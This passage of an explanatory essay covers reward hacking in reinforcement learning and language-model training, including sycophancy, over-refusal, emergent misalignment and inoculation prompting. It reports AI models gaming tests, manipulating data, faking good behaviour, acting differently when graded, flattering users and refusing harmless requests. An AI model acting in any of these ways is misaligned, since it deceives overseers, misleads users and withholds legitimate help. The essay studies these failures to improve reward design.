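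Larger networks don't always make an agent more capable, so Pan and colleagues also varied other things. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, its return under the misspecified reward stayed about the same, but the true return fell. In *Riverraid*, longer training with too little weight on smooth movement eventually lowered the true return, although the table lists that reward as harmless. The table covers only network size, so a "no" in it doesn't rule out harm from other changes.

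A strong correlation between the two rewards did little to prevent gaming. In most of the cases they were still positively correlated after training. Average speed was the exception, with a negative correlation to the true reward. *Correlated Proxies*, which uses the same traffic problem, finds instead that higher average speed clearly goes with shorter commutes. The findings probably differ because the correlation depends on who is driving. When people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter trips, but this stops being true once an agent learns to strand a few cars. By that paper's definition, the agent that stops on the ramp is hacking its reward, because commuters do worse than under typical human driving.

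The epidemic result is less clearly a failure. The agent set the level of social distancing in a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. Its reward covered public health and the economy but left out the political damage restrictions can cause. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because strict rules with few visible infections may provoke unrest, though many people would call it good policy.

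In the insulin case, larger agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues judge the treatment by its expected cost to a poorer patient. At their prices of \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, and the larger agents' treatment cost more than it saved. A patient who could afford it might well prefer it. Whether the agent did worse therefore depends on whose budget counts, just as the judgment in the other health case depends on how much weight politics deserves. The stranded commuters are the clearest example of an agent harming some people to improve an average.

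### Evidence from social terms and evidence from task rewards

Only some of these cases involve a reward term added for the sake of other people or the surroundings. Agents gamed such terms in training when they stopped paying a partner that kept working, shifted income between tax years, put a rescued vase back on the belt or took a customer's sushi. The envious agents that pressed a button to destroy a neighbour's apples and the Pac-Man that refused to move also count. All of these cases occurred in small games, and the evidence on unpaid work comes from one master's thesis.

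Driving falls in between, because a collision penalty protects other people but also the car and its passengers. In the only observed case of gaming, the car drove too slowly.

The remaining evidence comes from ordinary task rewards. The highway agent's reward had no added term for considerate driving and measured the driving task poorly. The same is true of the test agent that kept creating moderate risks and the video-game character that died on purpose. These cases are still relevant to social terms because the learning algorithm receives the whole reward as a single number and treats every part of it alike. A designer who adds a bonus for average patient satisfaction should expect a solution like the highway agent's.

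These results don't show how often social terms get gamed, because Pan and colleagues deliberately chose nine flawed rewards and Krakovna and colleagues built their grids to provoke particular failures. Five out of nine is therefore not an estimate of the risk for a carefully designed reward.

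## How language models game rewards for good conduct

In the simulated games, designers could calculate a social term from the number of apples eaten or vases broken. There is no formula for whether a paragraph is kind, so the developer of a language model usually trains a second model to score what the first one writes. The first model then learns to raise those scores, which it can sometimes do without behaving better.

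### Where the scores come from

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Its developer then trains it to imitate examples of good answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*, and after that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this stage works for its chatbot, ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training program rates them using reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules of conduct, and whether users like it.

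A program can compute some of these scores, for example by running tests on code the model has written. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers use a *reward model*. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to score each response so that the scores predict their choices. Under the usual formula, which MORAL also applies to people's comparisons, a larger gap between two scores means a more confident prediction.

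A language model can also do the comparing. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one to judge harmlessness. They showed it a conversation, two possible responses and a principle picked at random from a list of 16, then recorded the probability it gave to each response. One principle was to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. They then trained a single reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so each response got one score that didn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness.

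### Harsh answers, stock comfort and refusals

Models trained on this reward became significantly less harmful, but with too much training they began to game it. They answered harmful prompts too harshly, or added stock reassurance to most of their answers. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no and explained why. It then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen, although nothing in the question suggested the user needed comfort. A warm phrase probably earns a slightly higher score in almost any sensitive conversation, so a model that keeps training on the score ends up using it everywhere.

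The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses, and they found that using many principles made the reward model more robust. In one version, the judging model reasoned in writing before choosing, and its preference labels were nearly always close to 0 or 100 percent. Models trained on those labels gave more extreme responses, and restricting the labels to between 40 and 60 percent helped. This may be because, under the formula, the reward model needs a gap of 4.6 points between two responses to predict a preference of 99 percent but only 0.4 points to predict 60 percent, so an extreme response has less to gain. The researchers judged these improvements mostly by eye.

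Anthropic's earlier models scored well on harmlessness by saying "I can't answer that", though its new models were virtually never evasive. The researchers suspected that the cause was their instructions to human judges, which asked them only to pick the more harmless response. A refusal does no harm, so judges who followed the instructions would often have preferred it, and the reward model would have learned the same preference.

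Researchers call it *over-refusal* when a model refuses a harmless request, usually because the request resembles a harmful one. A reward that counts only harm does not penalize over-refusal, so a model can avoid penalties by refusing too much, as the Pac-Man agent did by staying in its starting position.

### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

The Constitutional AI results are from 2022, and developers have since changed what they reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the change at OpenAI. OpenAI's models up to o3 learned to judge from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. The researchers gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it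 was phrased a little more suspiciously.

For GPT-5, OpenAI stopped rewarding correct refusals and scored the content of the answer. One reward model rates its safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it offers safe alternatives or explains a refusal well. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the model can answer in four ways (the scores are invented):

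| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety rules and a referral to a professional | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| A general outline with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Full instructions and a bare refusal both earn nothing, so the model can't get the reward just by refusing. But the last row shows that the product still lets the model trade safety for helpfulness. When a fully safe answer can't help much, a mildly unsafe one may earn more. This follows from the formula, and how often it matters depends on how steeply the safety score falls for small violations.

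In an experiment that changed only the safety training, human reviewers rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for a model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent. GPT-5 was also safer and more helpful than o3, though those two models differ in many other ways.

The evidence on over-refusal is weaker. Helpfulness, scored automatically from 1 to 4, rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point. A bare refusal scores 1 even when refusing is right, so some of that gain comes from refusing more politely. On harmless prompts, where a drop in over-refusal would show up, the gain was significant but small. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of similar work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

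### A reward for users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, noted that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

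In a fuller account published in May, OpenAI explained that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

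Adding a reward for approval can make training favour flattery even when the primary reward is unchanged. In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell a gadget. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The primary reward alone favours the frank answer. If the developer adds approval with a weight of 0.5, the frank answer totals 1.00 and the flattering one 1.05, so training now favours the flattering answer.

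In its account, OpenAI gives no weights or scores and calls its diagnosis an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI thinks each may have contributed to the flattery. The case is good evidence that a mixture of rewards can produce flattery in a widely used product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

Testing missed the problem partly because it relied on the same kind of evidence. Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up ratings and other measures. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it launched the update.

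### How adding rewards together can hide one of them

A reward can also lose influence in the arithmetic that turns scores into updates. OpenAI doesn't say that this happened to GPT-4o, but the problem affects a widely used training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The training program adds up each response's rewards and normalises the total $r_i$ by comparing it with the rest of the group:

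$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Responses with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose two responses each receive a reward of 0 or 1 for a correct answer and another of 0 or 1 for a considerate tone. If the first response earns neither reward and the second is correct but rude, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the normalised scores are −1 and +1. If the second response is also considerate, the totals are 0 and 2 and the mean and standard deviation are both 1. The normalised scores are still −1 and +1, so the considerate tone has no effect on the update.

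*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem and proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them. In the first case, the two responses tie on tone, so tone contributes 0 and the scores are still −1 and +1. In the second, both rewards contribute, and the scores are −2 and +2. (The paper uses a slightly different standard deviation, which makes all these numbers smaller by the same factor.) The method then rescales the scores across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the problem and the fix in the same way.

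Separate normalisation also helps when the rewards have different ranges. Suppose correctness runs from −3 to 3 and tone from 0 to 1, and the model writes four responses:

| Response | Correctness | Tone | Total, normalised | Normalised separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and considerate | 3 | 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Correct and rude | 3 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong and considerate | −3 | 1 | −0.82 | 0 |
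| Wrong and rude | −3 | 0 | −1.15 | −2 |

With the ordinary method, a considerate tone is worth 0.33 and a correct answer 1.97, so tone has little effect. With separate normalisation, each is worth 2, so a wrong but considerate answer ties with a correct but rude one unless the designer gives tone a lower weight.

The fix has limits. Tone scores of 0.50 and 0.51 normalise to −1 and +1, just as 0 and 1 do, so a trivial difference can have a large effect. The fix also fails to separate some ties. Liu and colleagues mention three responses that all total 1, because two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. They say their method would give these responses non-zero scores. Each reward taken alone does give non-zero scores, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for all three responses.

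The method brought modest gains when Liu and colleagues trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for following a format. Over five runs, separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and the rate of following the format from 76.3 to 80.7 percent.

Their tests with maths problems are more useful for designing social rewards. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Brevity is much easier to learn, and with either method the model reached nearly full marks for it within about 100 training steps, while correctness dropped. Cutting the weight on brevity to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. A weight can therefore fail because one reward is easier to earn than the other, as well as because it misses policies off the convex hull. Stock reassurance may have spread for a similar reason, since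 adding a warm sentence is easier than writing a better answer.

Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. On a set of hard competition problems, a model's score fell from 55.4 to 53.1 percent after training with separately normalised rewards for correctness and brevity. Training with the conditional reward instead raised the score to 57.7 percent, though 12.3 percent of answers exceeded the length limit, compared with 0.2 percent under the separate rewards. A designer could likewise reward kindness only when an answer is true. Liu and colleagues tested tool use, maths and code, so how well this works for social rewards is not yet known.

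### A personality reward that spread

The next case concerns a reward for style and has little to do with ethics, but OpenAI measured how far the effect of one small reward spread, which developers rarely report. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called "Nerdy". By GPT-5.4, Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. OpenAI traced this to the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets its researchers checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers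 to the same task without those words.

The training program applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins rose under that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, from a much lower starting point. OpenAI suspects that supervised fine-tuning then reinforced the habit, because developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

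OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention goblins. A distinctive word is easy to count, but if a reward for warmth had taught the model to agree a little too readily, that habit could have spread in the same way and been much harder to spot.

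### Good conduct only in chat

The effects of rewarding good conduct can also fail to spread when developers want them to. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found an example in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025). They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with tests the models could cheat. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake good behaviour. Researchers call such broad misconduct from narrow training *emergent misalignment*.

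Anthropic's researchers then gave these models ordinary safety training, which rewarded good answers to chat-style prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-style tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in *agentic* tasks, where a model works independently using software tools. The models earned the maximum safety reward on the prompts that were scored, but the training had much less effect on their conduct elsewhere. This gap can arise without any plan to deceive, because training changes behaviour most in situations like those it covers.

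Dubiński and colleagues reproduced a mild form of this with supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, which made it misbehave in general conversation, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After that, it gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions. When they asked it to format its answers like code, bad answers were about ten times as common, but still made up only 0.41 percent of its answers.

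The effect was much larger when training mixed good and bad examples from the start. Trained on 20 percent flawed code and 80 percent harmless chat, GPT-4o gave bad answers to less than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions but to 22.3 percent of questions with the code format. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were sound recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

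Other work suggests that conduct depends heavily on context even without such training. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave models two nearly identical jobs that involved checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and reporting the result. Models manipulated the data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5 percent when preparing a grant renewal. The comparison doesn't show what caused the difference, which may have nothing to do with rewards.

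*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training a model on examples of good conduct can make it misbehave, because behaviour that is right in one setting may be wrong in another. Tests of general good conduct missed the resulting faults. Adding general examples of good conduct to the training data didn't fix them, but adding examples from the affected area helped a great deal. If a model behaves well only in chat, these results suggest scoring its conduct in agentic tasks too.

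### Rewording the training prompt

Penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to hide them instead of giving them up. Anthropic's researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learns to cheat in training, but it mostly doesn't develop other misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced this emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in Anthropic's study. Anthropic's explanation is that models learn to associate cheating with bad character from their pretraining text, and that permission to cheat lets them do so without taking on the rest of that character.

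Jose and Stastny tested this independently with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests, along with hints on how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time, and they scored higher on tests of other misconduct, such as blackmail and framing a colleague. Jose and Stastny trained other models with an extra line in the prompt that described cheating as aligned behaviour in this case. These models cheated too, but they scored about the same on the misconduct tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

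Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same benefit without changing the prompt. Before the coding tasks, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. When questioned, the model described cheating favourably and held to this view in debate. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models not trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 per run against 0.25 to 0.36. A model's statements about a behaviour are evidently a poor predictor of how training on that behaviour will affect it.

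Results from other studies are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models trained with a reworded prompt cheated nearly 100 percent of the time in training, but almost never after the researchers removed the wording. Golechha and colleagues, who also tried to replicate Anthropic's study, found no measurable benefit.

Even when rewording works, the bad behaviour may remain and reappear under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to identify as Hitler, using the training prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, most of the resulting models never or hardly ever called themselves Hitler, while models trained without it did so 31 percent of the time. When tested with the prompt, the models trained on it called themselves Hitler nearly every time. They also did so at substantial rates when told never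 to adopt unexpected characters. In other experiments in the paper, the effects were weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on written reasoning, both of which are closer to Anthropic's method.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup measure, Claude Mythos Preview. Because a user could bring the unwanted behaviour back by typing the prompt's permissive wording, Africa and Holmes replace that wording with an invented word that exists only during training. For one model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the plain English wording produced bad answers 32 percent of the time after a standard form of inoculation, but only 0.1 percent of the time after their version. The method also worked on examples of reward hacking. It largely failed on harassment and on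 sycophancy, where it reduced the rate at which that model endorsed a user's wrong answer only from 29.8 to 27.4 percent.

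## Testing a shaped reward and repairing it

A reward is a rule for scoring behaviour, so before training an agent, a designer can write out example behaviours by hand and calculate their scores. This takes a few minutes. Training takes longer, and an agent that has learned to game its reward can look successful until somebody watches what it does.

### Scoring a few policies before training

Suppose a hospital robot has a parcel to deliver, and the designer would like it to mop up a puddle in the corridor on the way. The robot earns 10 for the delivery and loses 0.1 on every step, and an episode ends at the delivery or after 100 steps. The designer drafts three versions of the social term and works out the total for six policies, without discounting:

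| Policy | Steps | +3 per puddle mopped | −3 if a camera sees a puddle at the end | −3 if floor sensors detect water at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 100 | −10 | −13 | −13 |
| Ignore the puddle and deliver | 10 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Mop, then deliver (intended) | 20 | 11 | 8 | **8** |
| Spill water and mop it up all shift (10 puddles) | 100 | **20** | −10 | −10 |
| Spill one more puddle, mop both, deliver | 30 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
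| Push a trolley over the puddle and deliver | 13 | 8.7 | **8.7** | 5.7 |

With a bonus for mopping, the robot scores highest by spilling water all shift so it can mop it up. If the designer instead penalizes any puddle the camera sees at the end, the robot scores highest by hiding the puddle under a trolley, which is quicker than mopping. The intended policy scores highest only when sensors in the floor detect puddles, and then by just one point.

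The table includes doing nothing, looping, causing harm and then repairing it, and hiding the evidence, but it covers only exploits the designer thinks of. If the robot can sweep the water into a side room that has no sensors and still deliver in fewer than 20 steps, it earns more reward than the intended policy does, and the table doesn't show this.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this kind of check to published work in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. For each of the ten rewards, they compared the total for a car that stays parked with the total for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both totals for nine of the rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crashing car the higher total.

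The other two rewards passed that test, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes each reward would tolerate before staying parked scored better. Suppose a reward pays 10 per kilometre and charges 100 for a crash, and the trip is 10 kilometres long. A completed trip scores 100, a crash halfway scores $50 - 100 = -50$, and staying parked scores 0. A car that completes one trip in three averages zero, the same as a parked car. It covers 20 kilometres for every two crashes, or 10 kilometres per crash. In general, the break-even distance is

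$$\text{kilometres per crash} = \frac{\text{penalty for a crash}}{\text{reward per kilometre}}$$

A designer who wants no more than one crash per million kilometres therefore needs a penalty worth a million kilometres of progress.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving above parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 does. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they say should not be held to the standards of real roads. A trained car may drive more safely than its reward requires, so these figures do not show how often trained cars would crash.

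The same calculation is worth doing for a social term. At a weight of 2, the hospital robot in the first example took the detour around the patient. But with 10 points for a delivery and no discounting, a delivery with four knocks still scores 2. If the detour is blocked, the robot therefore scores higher by pushing through than by staying in the dock.

A very large penalty can teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to full size as the agent improves. Because the small penalty is temporary, the agent finishes training on the reward the designer wants.

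They also recommend writing the true reward and any shaping separately. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They studied eight of these 13 rewards in detail, and none of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

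Two terms can also penalize the same thing. In one driving example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car, so the reward counts that damage twice but harm to a pedestrian only once. A hospital robot penalized for contact and again for its own dents would have the same bias.

### Logging each term during training

The learning algorithm uses only the total reward, but the designer should record every term in it, along with at least one measure that is not part of the reward. If the hospital robot switched from delivering parcels to lunging at a patient and backing away, its shaped return would rise from 8.1 to 9.5, and a graph of the total would look like progress. Separate graphs would show the courtesy bonus climbing while deliveries fell to zero. With several agents, the designer needs a record for each one, because transfers between them cancel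 out in the group's total.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which researchers scored language models separately on the intended task and on how often they cheated. The researchers also tracked how many steps a new exploit took to become a model's usual approach. In some set-ups, the models found an exploit by chance, earned a reward for it and then used it more and more. A designer who logs how often the exploit occurs can stop the run while its use is still growing.

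In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to automate the search. They trained agents with five algorithms in 15 environments and ran six detectors on the results. One detector flags an episode if the ratio between the training reward and a measure of the true objective departs from its normal value. Another flags an episode if the two stop rising and falling together. A third learns which sequences of three actions are normal and flags unusual ones.

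Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged that the agent was gaming its reward in 21.3 percent of them. Against these labels, the combined detectors had a precision of 78.4 percent (the share of flagged episodes that were gaming) and a recall of 81.7 percent (the share of gaming episodes that were flagged). At these rates, they would catch about 375 of the 459 gaming episodes, miss 84, and raise about 100 false alarms.

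False alarms become a bigger problem when gaming is rare. The detectors flagged about 6 percent of innocent episodes. If only 1 episode in 100 involved gaming, the same error rates would give about 82 correct alarms and 600 false ones in 10,000 episodes, so seven out of eight alarms would be wrong. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but Shihab and colleagues estimate that raising precision to 85–90 percent would lower recall to 65–70 percent.

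A more basic limitation is that the detectors need a measure of the true objective. Designers can measure whether an agent finishes a game or saves energy, but if they could measure whether patients felt respected, they would have much less need for a proxy. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply where people disagree about the objective. The preprint gives two values, 0.808 and 0.863, for the same standard measure of the combined detectors' accuracy, so its figures are best read as approximate.

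A controlled experiment with 600 training runs can help designers choose an initial reward. Agents gamed the reward less when it was closer to the true objective and when it gave feedback more often. They gamed complex rewards slightly more. Adding a social term makes a reward more complex, so the term must bring the reward close enough to the true objective to offset the added gaming.

### Testing the trained agent

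After training, the designer should judge the agent by measures it was not trained on and also report its shaped return. Most of the eight autonomous-driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined did not compare policies by return. Without that comparison, a reader could not tell whether a car that crashed often had failed to learn or had learned what the reward encouraged.

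Knox and colleagues suggest a direct way to test a shaped reward. The designer takes a recording in which the agent behaves badly, changes it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and calculates the reward for both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably contains a loophole. For the lunging robot, the edited version would show it stopping at a polite distance, waiting for the patient to pass and delivering the parcel. This version would not earn the bonus for backing away, and the comparison would show how much that bonus was worth.

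Independent measures also have weaknesses. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how often a safety driver takes over, and observers sometimes use collision reports to calculate miles per collision. A nervous safety driver takes over often, which worsens the takeover rate but may improve miles per collision, because some takeovers prevent crashes. Knox and colleagues conclude that the two figures together give a somewhat clearer picture than either alone.

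Outside organisations now run such tests on language models. Two public tests of cheating, *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie*, are listed in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The startup Gray Swan tested finished models in 25 scenarios, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports reward hacking rates from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The spread suggests that the developer's choices matter a great deal. However, the test only covers cheating on tasks, and a model that rarely cheats could still flatter its users.

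Tests should vary whether the agent appears to be under evaluation, because testing only ordinary conversation can miss problems. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a version of its Claude Opus model that it had deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable rewards. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog post about the study, this model was no worse than ordinary Opus on tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

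A finding of no gaming also applies only to the agent tested, because gaming can appear abruptly when a designer trains a more capable agent on the same reward.

### Tuning the reward until the agent behaves

The obvious response to a failed test is to adjust a weight, retrain and repeat until the agent looks right. Knox and colleagues studied the rewards of ten groups in detail. Eight of the groups described their design process, and all eight had worked this way.

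A designer who tunes a reward by testing it on agents is fitting it to one algorithm, one environment and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, which gives it time to find exploits that the earlier agents never reached. Tuning also makes it harder to compare algorithms, because the reward favours the one the designer tuned it for.

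*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Serena Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes two faults in this practice: overfitting and invalid task specifications. A reward overfits if it works only in the set-up where the designer tuned it. It is an invalid specification if the total reward does not favour doing the task, even when each individual reward looks sensible. The courier's bonus of 2 for each piece of litter it picked up is an example.

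Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may use it to tune shaping that is separate from the true reward and meant only to speed up learning. They may also change the true reward if watching an agent shows them that their original description of the task was wrong. In the puddle example, adding floor sensors after seeing a robot hide the puddle would qualify, but raising the camera penalty from 3 to 5 would not. The higher penalty also wouldn't help, because the hidden puddle never triggers it.

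Repairs that go beyond tuning usually involve a trade-off. Shihab and colleagues combined several, including rebalanced rewards and constraints on behaviour. This reduced gaming by 54.6 percent and performance by 9.1 percent. They expect worse trade-offs outside controlled experiments, partly because agents may learn to evade detection.

### Rebuilding the terms from outcomes

If a term rewards the wrong behaviour, the most thorough repair is to start again from the outcomes the designer cares about. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a three-step procedure for this.

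The designer first lists the goals of the task and keeps asking why each one matters. Avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, so the reward should measure how long the trip takes. In a hospital, the reason for keeping a metre away from patients might be to prevent falls and fright. The designer then picks a measure for each outcome. If an agent could game one measure, Shi and Knox advise using several that it can satisfy together only by behaving roughly as intended.

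Their example shows how hard this step is. For the goal of minimising collisions, they suggest measuring peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. But a car that rolls slowly into a pedestrian and pushes him over might barely register on either measure.

The second step removes measures that are redundant or expensive. The designer draws a diagram of which measures cause which others. A measure is *covered* if the reward includes it, or if all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of measures that covers everything the designer cares about, by looking for the cheapest way to cut every path through the diagram.

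Suppose a robot frightens patients by moving fast or coming close. Asking patients about fright takes 5 units of effort, while measuring speed and distance takes 1 each. The cover that takes the least effort measures speed and distance and drops the question about fright. This works only if the diagram is complete. If noise also frightens patients and the designer left it out, the reward won't penalize the robot for being noisy. The reward also describes how the robot should move instead of how patients should feel, which is the problem the first step was meant to solve. By removing overlapping measures, the algorithm may also undo the protection against gaming that Shi and Knox recommend.

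In the third step, a person answers questions about invented outcomes, such as whether ten deliveries with one knock are better than six with none. The program picks each question so that the answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. With two terms, only the ratio of the weights matters, so a single angle between 0° and 90° can represent them. Ten answers narrow that range to less than a tenth of a degree. With more terms, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms.

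Each question concerns only weights that are still possible, so the answers can never contradict one another. But one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the right weights, and later answers will not reveal the mistake. The result is also a weighted sum, so it cannot select a balanced policy that lies below the line between two extremes. Shi and Knox prove that their algorithms work as described, but they have not tested whether people who follow the procedure design better rewards.

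### Capping or gating the social term

A cheaper repair is to limit what an agent can earn from the social term. In the hospital corridor, the robot earned a bonus with a weight of 2 each time it backed away from a patient, and lunging forever was worth about 9.5. Suppose the designer pays the bonus at most once per episode. Lunging once and then delivering by the short route is now worth

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 8.36$$

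while delivering straight away is worth 8.1. The parcel arrives, which is a large improvement. But the robot still lunges at the patient once, to collect the bonus, and then knocks against her on the way past. The cap also removes any reason to make way for a second patient.

A *gate* pays the social term only if some other condition holds. If the designer holds back the courtesy bonuses until the parcel arrives, a robot that lunges $n$ times first has a return of

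$$0.9^{\,2+2n}\,(10 + 2n)$$

This is 8.1 without lunging and 7.87 with one lunge, so the robot goes straight to the office, knocking against the patient on the way. If the designer doubles the weight to make courtesy matter more, lunging twice yields 9.57 and becomes the best choice. Gating has stopped the endless loop at both weights, but the term still doesn't produce courtesy.

Gating a shaped term works better when the term itself is sound, as when Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers. Singh and colleagues instead gate the task reward, withholding it once violations in an episode exceed a budget.

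For language models, Fu and colleagues (2025) proposed bounded rewards in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. One way to bound a reward model's score $r$ is to compare it with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference answer and use

$$\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. Under the usual formula for reward models, this is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Suppose a stock phrase of comfort adds one point to the raw score. In an answer as good as the reference, it raises the bounded reward from 0.50 to 0.73. In an answer that is already four points ahead, it raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. A model therefore gains little by piling further tricks onto an answer that scores well.

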